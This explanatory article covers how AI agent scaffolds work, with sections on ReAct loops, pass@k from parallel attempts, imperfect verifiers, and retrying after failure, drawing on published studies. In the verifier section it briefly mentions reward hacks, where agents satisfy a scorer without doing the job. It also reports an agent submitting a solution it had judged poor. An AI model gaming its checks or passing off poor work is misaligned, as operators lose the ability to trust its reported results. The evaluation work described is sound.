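# AI agents that run continuously, try in parallel and adapt after failure

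## What does an agent do that a single question to a model does not?

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model inside ordinary software, called a scaffold, that carries out what the model writes. The scaffold runs a command, opens a file or loads a web page, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. Programmers began to build agents this way around 2022, and by 2026 agents were repairing software, proving theorems and finding security flaws, sometimes running unattended for days. The same model can therefore do much more work, or harm, with one scaffold than with another. This matters for safety testing because a developer tests a model before release with the scaffolds available then, and users keep building new ones afterwards.

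In single-shot use, someone asks a model once and takes its first answer. Suppose a programmer has a small program that counts the days between two dates. A test, which is a few lines of code that run the program on a known case, expects two days between 28 February and 1 March 2024, because 2024 was a leap year, but the program returns one. The programmer pastes the code and the error message into a chat window, and the model writes a corrected version but does not run it. The programmer still has to copy the new code into the file, run the test and, if it fails again, come back with the next error message, all of which an agent does itself.

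### One round after another

An agent runs the model's commands and also returns the results to the model. *Unit 3*, a set of course notes from the University of California San Diego, builds an agent in stages. The first version of the agent lacks the return step. A model turns a request in ordinary language into a command for Git, the program developers use to keep versions of their code, and a short script runs the command and prints the output. When the user asks whether the code has a "remote", a linked copy elsewhere, the script prints a blank line. The blank probably means no, but the model can't explain it because the output went only to the screen.

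A working agent closes that gap by putting each result into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. In the date program, the model's first action is to run the tests, and the scaffold returns the message that the program gave one day where the test expected two. The model calls for the file, and the scaffold adds the file's text to the context. Then the model writes a change: February gets 29 days in every year that divides by four. The scaffold saves it and reruns the tests. The 2024 case passes, but a test for 1900 now fails, since 1900 was not a leap year. The model adds an exception for century years, both tests pass, and the agent stops. (A current model would probably get a calendar rule right at the first try. In a program of several hundred files, where the fault may lie in any of them, running the code is much harder to do without.)

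*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form. At step t the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a an action, and it picks the next action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). The model supplies the policy, and its weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change while the agent runs. Everything the agent has found out about the date program is in the context, so if that history were erased, the agent would be back at the first failing test.

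An action is worth little if its result never reaches the agent's context. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, saw this with Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, on a task that allowed only a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, the agent used most of its queries in an automated script that did not print the answers, so it learned nothing from them.

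The tests in the example act as a verifier, which is anything that shows the agent or its operator whether an attempt succeeded. A verifier can miss failures. The repaired date program passes both tests but is still wrong about the year 2000, which was a leap year, and the agent stopped because no test covered that case. Software can score METR's tasks, but its staff still search the finished runs for reward hacks, in which an agent satisfies the scorer without doing the job. The loop is also more useful when the verifier is good. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that extra effort helped most where agents could check their own work, as in code, mathematics and computer security.

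An agent uses more tokens with every round. Tokens are the units in which developers count what a model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one. An agent's token budget is the number it may use on a task before the operator stops it. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task and OpenAI's GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. The broader term is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, as distinct from the computation used to train it.

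### ReAct and Triframe

The simplest common scaffold takes its name from the ReAct paper, in which the model writes two kinds of output. An action affects the outside world and brings back an observation. A "thought" only adds a sentence to the context, such as a plan or a note of what has already failed. The paper used a frozen model, Google's PaLM, and showed it one to six worked examples.

ReAct tested whether the thoughts helped by running the same prompts without them. The main test was ALFWorld, a text game where a player finds and handles objects in a simulated house. Over 134 unseen games, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time and the best action-only prompt 45%, though the average for ReAct prompts was 57%. Another system, trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, reached 37%. On a simulated shopping site, ReAct bought the right product in 40% of cases,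 compared with 30% without thoughts and about 60% for human experts.

Looking things up did not help on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. ReAct scored 27.4%, while the same model reasoning from memory scored 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found that invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of ReAct's. ReAct instead sometimes failed because the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. The researchers capped ReAct at seven steps on HotpotQA, and at five on a related fact-checking test, because more steps did not improve the results.

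Some of the gains may come from the worked examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to the close similarity between the examples and the test tasks, not to mixing thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, disrupted performance. This is a serious objection to the 2022 explanation of the scores, but a weaker objection to the loop itself, because an agent that runs a test gets information that prompting cannot supply.

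AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, the documentation for the institute's testing software, still uses the name ReAct for a loop in which an agent keeps using tools until the model submits an answer. If the model stops early, it gets a reminder to continue. The operator can allow more submissions after a wrong answer, limit the tokens, and turn on compaction, which shortens the history when it is about to overflow the context window.

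Before each action in Triframe, one of METR's own scaffolds, an advisor suggests a strategy. Several actors then each propose an action in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The advisor, actors and raters are all subagents, which are separate uses of a model, each with a narrower job. The scaffold executes only the top-rated proposal, then repeats the cycle. For the date program, the actors might draft four different edits, and the scaffold would apply one of them to the file. Triframe uses extra tokens to avoid bad actions, and it relies on the raters' judgement before any test has run.

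Commercial scaffolds fall between these two. METR describes OpenAI's Codex as a simple loop much like ReAct, and Anthropic's Claude Code as a simple loop that can start subagents to search code or plan. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a scaffold that helps one model may hinder another.

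### More rounds or more attempts

An operator can use spare tokens in two ways. The inner loop, described so far, adds rounds to one attempt, each building on the last. The outer loop starts the task over. Each new attempt gets a clean copy of the faulty date program and an empty history, and runs until it succeeds, fails or uses up its budget. One attempt may patch the rule for February, as before. Another may replace the function with a call to the programming language's built-in date library, which would also get the year 2000 right. Both repairs pass the tests, so the verifier's results don't show the operator which is better.

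The two loops suit different work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, "where each fix reveals new problems" that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such work needs the inner loop. By contrast, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task in METR's sense, because an operator can assign them all at once.

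Retrying a task helps only when the outcome varies between attempts. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second or third attempt could succeed after a failed first one only in that last group. Six runs are too few to prove that the agent can't do a task, and more runs might produce a rare success on tasks it failed every time.

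### From Auto-GPT to the agents of 2026

Agents reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, about six months after the ReAct paper, when independent developers released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two free programs that repeatedly prompted OpenAI's GPT-4. Fortune (2023) described BabyAGI as software that turned a model which normally "just outputs words" into an assistant that could act across the internet. The first prompt gave GPT-4 a goal, such as a week's meal plan, and asked for a to-do list; later prompts had it work through the items one by one. Both programs worked badly, and a reviewer for Tom's Hardware found no practical use that either handled well. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), GPT-4 would make a small mistake early on, fail to correct it and become more confused as it went, and most people had abandoned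 both programs by the end of the year. By early 2026 agents were finishing much larger tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which means that it completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models were improving rapidly at the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were getting harder to measure.

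The basic loop changed far less over those years than the models inside it. Early in 2024, the software company StackBlitz tried to build a product that would write a whole application from one prompt. The company said the attempt failed because the models of the time did not write accurate enough code. Its developers tried again with the new models of mid-2024 and decided the results were good enough for a product.

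Understanding AI traces the difference to training. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student, trained a neural network to imitate how Ross played a racing game. Ross seldom left the middle of the road, so the recordings contained hardly any examples of steering back to it. Once the network drifted a little, it faced unfamiliar situations, drifted further and went off the track. GPT-4 had learned mainly by imitating human text and may have failed in the same way, with every extra token another chance to drift. During 2024 AI companies put a growing share of their training budgets into the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model tries problems and gets automatic feedback on whether it succeeded, so it also practises recovering from its own errors. The article offers this as a likely explanation of the Auto-GPT failures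 that has not been tested, but it fits what happened at StackBlitz. A loop gives a model more chances to use its ability to recover from errors, and in 2023 models had little of that ability.

### What the loop makes possible

Running a model that can recover from mistakes in a loop gives its operator options that a single question does not. The operator can run many attempts in parallel, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds (called pass@k for k attempts). The operator can also let the agent change its approach after a failure and leave it running unattended. None of this changes the model's weights. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* noted at the time that Auto-GPT and BabyAGI did not train models but called existing ones.

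Even Auto-GPT could sometimes change its approach after a failure. In The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, a user recalls asking it to find French restaurants. When its Google queries found nothing suitable, it rewrote its own code to try new queries on another search engine. Much stronger agents can still fail to adapt. METR watched Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, draw up a four-step plan and identify its solution as poor only at the fourth step. It submitted the solution anyway, without going back to try another approach.

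The New Atlantis considers the user's ability to walk away the real break with ChatGPT, where a person has to type a new query at every dead end. Auto-GPT kept going until it finished, ran out of money or was told to stop. An agent's time horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the agent can keep going. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task at the edge of a 12-hour horizon may take an agent much less than 12 hours. Some models also showed signs of having been trained to work with users. At the end of many fully automatic runs, GPT-5 in the Codex scaffold wrote a short report to a user who did not exist, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git."

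## What do many parallel attempts add?

An agent can work without supervision, so its operator can start ten or a thousand copies of it on the same task, and only one has to succeed. An agent that usually fails can therefore still be useful, as long as its failures are partly due to chance and somebody can recognise a success.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the next, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

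pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and 45 attempts give 90%. Later attempts add less. The first ten raise the chance by 40 percentage points, while the last ten of the 45 raise it by fewer than seven. When p is small, reaching 90% takes about 2.3/p attempts. The formula also assumes that p stays the same, which is false when earlier failures change the task, as when a login page locks after too many wrong passwords.

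### Two agents with the same average

The number of tasks an agent solves over many attempts depends on how its successes are spread across tasks, as well as on its average success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts over a set of 100 tasks. If its chance of success is 5% on every task, 45 attempts at each will solve about 90 of them. If its chance is 10% on 50 of the tasks and zero on the other 50, the average is still 5%, but 45 attempts at each will solve only about 50 tasks, and further attempts will not solve the rest.

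For a given average p, extra attempts always help most when p is the same for every task, because a task that is already likely to succeed gains little from another try.

Success rates vary widely between real tasks, as METR found when it ran GPT-5 six times on each. With more attempts, GPT-5 might still solve some of the tasks it failed every time. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails six times in a row 74% of the time, but it would probably succeed at least once in 45 attempts.

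Sometimes p seems to be close to zero. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, the pass@k curve stayed almost flat as the number of attempts increased. A much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, gained from the first few attempts but less after the fourth. A 32-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on recordings of such tasks kept gaining, presumably because the training had raised p above zero on more tasks.

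### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows p in advance, so a tester has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The obvious way is to put the observed success rate into the formula. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs, the observed rate is 25%, and the formula gives 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, for four attempts. On average, this method underestimates pass@k. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

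Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used an estimator without this bias, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues. The tester makes n runs, counts c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For 12 runs with 3 successes, there are C(12, 4) = 495 possible groups of four. Of these, C(9, 4) = 126 contain only failed runs, so the estimated chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. The tester calculates this for each task and then averages over the tasks, which accounts for differences between tasks that an overall success rate hides. The method can't estimate the chance of success for more attempts than the tester ran.

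### Ten thousand samples

In 2024, developers and users often gave a model only one attempt at a problem. Brown and colleagues measured what more attempts would add. They used two sets of mathematics word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software. For the first four sets, two of Meta's Llama 3 models produced 10,000 independent answers to every problem. SWE-bench Lite requires an agent that can navigate a codebase, so the researchers ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in a scaffold and made 250 attempts at each fault.

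The DeepSeek agent fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43%. The proportional increase was largest for some very weak models. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000.

These results also show that the faults varied widely in difficulty. Five attempts fixed 29.6% of them. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58% and 250 would have fixed practically all.

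Coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, rose in a fairly regular way. Over several orders of magnitude, multiplying the number of samples by ten often added a similar number of percentage points. Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of problems, both negative when coverage is rising. A curve of this form drawn through the DeepSeek agent's results at one and 250 attempts predicts 27% at five, close to the measured 29.6%. The fit was noticeably worse for one of the Llama models on the formal proofs.

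The regularity probably comes from the spread of difficulty among the problems. Ten attempts solve many of the problems that have about a 10% chance of success per attempt, and a hundred solve many of those with about a 1% chance. If the problems are spread evenly over these scales, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about as many solved problems as the one before. The curve therefore describes a set of problems and is a poor guide to any single one. More attempts also may not help at all. The Pythia models, a family of older open models, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 tries, although one of them went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems.

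### Web agents and other results since

The pattern has held up with newer models. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models from three families answer factual questions from memory up to 1,024 times, and the same type of curve fitted the results well. On the trivia set TriviaQA, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 81.2% with 1,024 samples, close to the 81.4% reached by a model nearly nine times its size. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, which are more likely with a thousand tries at a short answer.

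*MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model of the same name on live websites. The model looks at screenshots of a browser and then clicks, scrolls or types. The researchers ran it five times on each task and applied the estimator above. When they capped each run at 30 steps, four parallel runs beat one by more than 20 percentage points. With a cap of 100 steps, using four runs instead of one raised the larger version's success rate from 78.2% to 94.7% on WebVoyager, a set of everyday web tasks, and from 35.3% to 60.5% on the harder Online-Mind2Web.

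On WebVoyager, three runs of at most 30 steps each also did better than a single run of up to 100, reaching 86.2% against 78.2%. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, because one wrong click can take an agent off course and a fresh start lets it avoid the consequences. The agent they tested was small and often failed to correct itself, so restarting may not beat continuing for an agent that recovers well.

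A weakness in the scoring is that the same AI judge chose the best run and decided whether it had succeeded. Whenever the judge wrongly passed a failed run, the score went up, and four runs gave it more chances to make that mistake than one.

On tasks with a graded score instead of a pass or a fail, the gains may run out sooner. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics chips, and reports that keeping the best of many independent agents "saturates quickly". This is to be expected if scores follow a bell curve. The best of ten attempts is then on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a hundred is 2.5 above it, so ten times the computation adds one standard deviation.

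### Attempts that repeat one another

Attempts can turn out differently because language models normally choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so 45 attempts at the date program would produce much the same repair, and if the first was wrong, the rest would be too. Randomness also helped MolmoWeb within a single run. An earlier version scored 61.4% on WebVoyager at zero temperature and 68.5% with random sampling, because without randomness the agent sometimes kept clicking on the same spot.

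However, randomness in the wording does not guarantee a different approach. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) compared the base version of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Both were used as agents that search for answers to questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that at least one attempt answered correctly.

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
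|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9 | 43.7 |
| 4 | 44.8 | 48.8 |
| 8 | 52.6 | 50.6 |
| 64 | 67.4 | 54.2 |

The trained model did far better than the base model with one attempt but clearly worse with 64, because its attempts had become too alike. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of attempts at the same question and divided the number of passages both had retrieved by the number either had retrieved. The average was 0.87 for the trained model and 0.36 for the base model. Training had made the model's usual line of search more reliable but reduced the unusual searches that occasionally succeeded.

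This result comes from one small model on one kind of task, and reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. Still, comparing models by a single attempt can mislead an operator who plans to run many, because the ranking can reverse.

### Finding the attempt that worked

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is correct. To use the correct answer, someone has to identify it among the attempts. Software tests can often do this automatically, but a research question may have no such test.

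Operators usually choose among parallel attempts by voting, which means taking the answer that most attempts agree on. Zhou and colleagues tested this on three sets of hard search questions. A single attempt was right 59.7% of the time. With 16 attempts, at least one was right for 90.9% of the questions, but voting selected a right answer for only 75.5%. A small model that they had trained to compare the evidence behind each answer did so for 78.6%.

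Voting fails whenever the model's most likely answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time, gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and gives another 30% of the time. With enough attempts, the model will almost certainly produce the right answer at least once, but voting will almost certainly select the most common wrong one.

Brown and colleagues found the same gap on a much larger scale. For one Llama model on mathematics problems, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from voting or from a second model that scored the answers rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

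Voting also does not correct mistakes that a model makes consistently. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), agents played a business game in which four firms order stock from one another. The agents' orders varied widely between runs even when customer demand was identical. Choosing the most common of 10 or even 100 proposed orders did not stabilize them. The researchers attribute this to systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog, which extra samples repeat.

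An operator can also ask a model to judge the attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised pass@k by roughly half, but the models' ability to choose the right attempt lagged behind, and sometimes the chosen answers got worse with more attempts. As an outside judge, GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the models' work than the models themselves.

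Li and colleagues suggest that a model finds its own way of reasoning easier to assess. Another possibility is that a model is too lenient with its own work. One of their measures of self-judgement looks only at correct attempts, so a model that approved everything it had done would score perfectly. GPT-5 may have done worse partly because it was strict.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Even a good automatic check limits what parallel attempts can add if it sometimes accepts wrong answers, because more attempts don't lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose that 5% of attempts are right, and that the check accepts all of these and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts the 50 right answers and 19 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 28% of the accepted answers are wrong. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 690 answers, of which 190 are wrong, which is the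 same share.

Suppose the operator takes the first answer that the verifier accepts. Within 45 attempts, the verifier accepts an answer 96% of the time, but the operator ends up with a right answer only 70% of the time. A perfect verifier would raise that to 90%. With the faulty one, no number of attempts would raise it above 72%.

This problem gets worse as right answers get rarer. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, 95% of the answers the same verifier accepts will be wrong. Yet thousands of attempts could help most on hard tasks where success is rare.

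Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this point to argue that repeated attempts may not be enough for a weak, cheap model to match a strong one. More attempts give the weak model more accepted answers, but each accepted answer is no more likely to be right. The weak model therefore can't catch up if its accepted answers are right less often than the strong model's first answer.

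To see whether this happens in practice, the three researchers used two collections of short programming exercises. Each collection has one version with a few tests per exercise and another with many more. They had models write dozens or hundreds of solutions to each exercise, kept those that passed the few tests, and ran them through the rest. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted solutions failed. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

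One exercise was to write a program that picks out the positive numbers in a list. A weak model's solution also cut off everything after each number's decimal point. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

This also casts doubt on some of the higher scores for repeated sampling. Brown and colleagues used each software project's own tests both to select a repair and to score it, so a faulty repair that passed the tests counted as a success. An operator with a new fault might not have such tests.

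In the example above, the share of wrong answers stays at 28%, but in experiments by Stroebl and colleagues it rose with the number of attempts. This is again because tasks differ in difficulty. Agents solve the easy tasks almost at once, so the tasks still open after several rejections are mostly hard ones. On those, an agent is more likely to produce a wrong answer that passes the check than a right one.

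Their model of this process divides tasks into easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B, they put 58% of the exercises in the easy group, with an 87% chance of a right answer per attempt, and 42% in the hard group, with a 13% chance. The verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these numbers, 16% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% of those accepted on the second and 58% on the third.

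Stopping early can therefore be better than making more attempts, even if computation is free. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. If wrong answers do enough harm, it is best to make no attempts at all.

The evidence that a limit exists is stronger than the evidence for how low it is in practice. The experiments covered short exercises and models that are now old, and much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. For some model families the share of wrong answers rose only slowly, so many more attempts remained worthwhile. The experiments also did not include agents that keep checking and improving a solution after it has passed. Better tests also help a great deal. In the first example, a verifier that accepted 0.1% of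 wrong answers instead of 2% would reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 28% to about 2%.

The limit disappears with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as the main example. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician writes the statement and its proof in a form that software can check step by step, and the software accepts only valid proofs. An operator can then run as many attempts as the budget allows and trust the first one that passes. If the checker runs out of time on a valid proof, the operator loses little, since another attempt may produce a proof it can check in time. However, the checker can't confirm that the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind.

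The limit also matters less to an operator who loses nothing from a wrong answer, or who can check the accepted answers by hand. In the first example, the verifier accepts 69 of 1,000 attempts, and 50 of those are right. An operator who checks the 69 in random order will usually find a right answer on the first or second try.

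## When does an agent learn from a failed attempt, and when does it repeat it?

Parallel attempts share no information, so if one attempt at the date program fails because it gets the year 1900 wrong, another can make the same mistake. An agent that continues after the failure, or starts again with a note about it, has information the first attempt lacked. This often helps, but agents also repeat calls they have just seen fail, and in some experiments the record of a failure made the next attempt worse.

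### New text, same weights

An agent's weights stay fixed while it runs, so it can learn from a failure only through changes in the text it reads before choosing its next action. After the date program fails a test, the context also contains the faulty edit and the test's output, which shows that the program counted two days between 28 February and 1 March 1900 where the test expected one. The model may also write a reflection, such as a note that century years need their own rule. Each of these additions changes which edits the model is likely to write next.

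Within an attempt, the scaffold adds this text routinely. A new attempt begins with an empty history, so the scaffold has to carry something over from the last one. *Reflexion* (2023) was an early account of how to do this with written reflection. After a failed attempt, the model turned the bare success-or-failure signal into a written summary, which the scaffold put into the context of the next attempt. Reflexion agents beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points on the ALFWorld household game over 12 rounds, by 20% on HotpotQA and by as much as 11% on a set of Python exercises. Kraishan (2026) points out in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that such methods assume the agent has already detected that something went wrong, which is often not the case.

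### Repeat, repair or abandon

The right response depends on the failure. If the date program's tests never ran because a connection dropped, the agent should repeat the step. If they ran and the 1900 case failed, the agent has to fix its edit, because running them again won't help. And if every patch breaks another year, it may do better to drop its own calendar rules and use the programming language's built-in date library.

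*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts failed tool calls in much the same way. If a service is briefly unavailable, the agent should send the same request again. If the error message identifies an empty field, the agent should correct the request. If the agent lacks permission, neither will work, so it should stop and tell the user.

Models often choose the wrong response to a failure, and they sometimes fail to retry when they should. When a tool's output showed a temporary error without advice, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. Woo and colleagues then restated the error and added a sentence of advice on the right response. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately faulty tools, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7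 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark. Because the advice named the action to take, the gains show that models can follow a diagnosis, but not whether they can diagnose errors themselves.

Repair also requires a model that can produce the corrected step. *DrSai* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built to analyse data for BESIII, a particle physics experiment in Beijing. The researchers ran ten measurement tasks ten times each with eight models and varied the number of retries allowed. Most models did better when allowed more retries, and several came close to a perfect score on most tasks. DeepSeek-R1 gained very little, and GPT-4o kept stalling because it could not write valid parameters for the tools.

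An agent that tries something different after a failure may still fail. Kraishan compared three pairs of models, each pair from the same family, with one model in each pair trained to reason at length before answering. After a tool failed, the reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than the other models, but they recovered no more of the tasks. They also detected failures 9.3 percentage points less often.

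### A task of 20 steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time. If it can't recover from a failed step, it completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

If the agent always notices a failure and can retry each step once, a step fails only if both tries fail. If the retry is also as reliable as the first try and independent of it, this happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%.

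This result depends largely on the assumption that a retry is independent of the first failure. A step that has failed once may be one of the harder ones, or the failure may have left something misleading in the context. If a failure raises the error rate of the retry to 50%, a step fails 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of the time, and the task succeeds with probability 0.975²⁰, or 60%. That is still much better than not retrying, at least when a failed try does no harm in the outside world, but it loses more than half of the benefit of an independent retry.

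### When a failure spoils the next try

Several researchers call this context contamination: the record of a failed attempt stays in the context and makes later attempts worse. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a mathematical model of it for agents that redo a whole task. An attempt is a chain of T steps and ends at the first error. In the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀. In every later attempt, each step fails with a higher probability, ε₁. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and each later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ, and the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

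1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

In the 20-step task, p₀ is 36%. If contamination doubles the error rate per step, from 5% to 10%, p₁ is 12%, because the extra risk compounds over 20 steps. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then 50%, compared with 74% if the agent clears its context before each one. To reach a 90% chance of success, the agent needs 16 attempts if it keeps its context and 6 if it clears it. As p₁ approaches zero, the number of attempts it needs without clearing grows without limit.

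Yang also proves that clearing the context always beats keeping it. This follows almost directly from the assumption that ε₁ is larger than ε₀. The model excludes failures that teach the agent something, so the theorem can't show whether agents learn from real failures.

The real-world evidence in the paper is thin. The company Verdent reported that its coding agent fixed 76.1% of a set of software faults at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If all three attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every fault, the second figure would have been 98.6%. Yang chose the value of p₁ that reproduces 81.2%, so the close fit does not test the model. Contamination may not be the cause of the shortfall. Another agent, which started afresh each time, also fell short, going from 33.2% with one attempt to 49.5% with five, where the same calculation predicts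 86.7%. Yang attributes that second shortfall to differences in difficulty between tasks, which could explain much of Verdent's too.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how seeing a tool call fail changes the probability that a model will write that call. The study gave the same faulty calls to six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the model saw it fail.

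The cause appears to be that language models tend to copy text already in their context. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded.", most of the effect remained. Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call's text. A more detailed error message and an instruction not to repeat failed calls each made almost no difference. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

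Clearing the context made repeated failures more common, the opposite of what Yang's theorem predicts. In 24 office tasks with one of the small models, 31% of failed actions exactly copied an earlier failed action when the record of failures stayed in the context, compared with 80% when the scaffold deleted it. This agent always chose the most likely token, so when the scaffold deleted a failure, the agent faced the same context as before and made the same choice. The two results are compatible because an agent that samples at random can do something different after a clean restart.

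Although the agent repeated itself less with the short descriptions, it completed only 33% of the tasks, compared with 42% with the ordinary record. With so few tasks, that difference could be chance. Many of the agent's failures had causes other than repetition, such as writing prose where the tool required a call.

It is unclear how far this applies to today's large models. Within a model family, the larger model was less prone to the effect, and Gumaan declines to extrapolate beyond the sizes tested. Much more capable models do sometimes repeat themselves. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini-3-Flash, when working one step at a time, made the same call with the same arguments more than once in 30–45% of task instances on two sets of questions. Kraishan, by contrast, found exact repeats rare in six models that included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1,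 although in up to 22.2% of trials an agent went back to the same tool at least three times in a row. The tests may explain part of the difference, since the faults in Kraishan's tests occurred only once, so the next call usually worked, whereas Gemini's searches could repeatedly return nothing.

Past errors can also do harm even when the agent doesn't repeat a failed call. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors once their own earlier errors are in the context. Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, kept going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns. This remedy suits only tasks where the older turns don't matter, which rules out most debugging. Prompting the model to check its own work did not fully remove the problem.

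*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes this line of work and reports that contamination did not depend on model size but disappeared when models reasoned before answering. The tests used simple sums and look-ups, not real software projects, but they suggest that contamination is a weakness of particular models and not an unavoidable result of retrying. That would fit the finding that newer models make better use of long budgets.

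### When a failure informs the next try

An agent that sees its failed first answer can rule that answer out when it tries again, which is a clear advantage over making an independent attempt. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, using a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One method drew independent answers. The other drew answers in pairs. If a verifier rejected the first answer in a pair, the model saw that answer again, with a message that it was wrong and a request to try something else.

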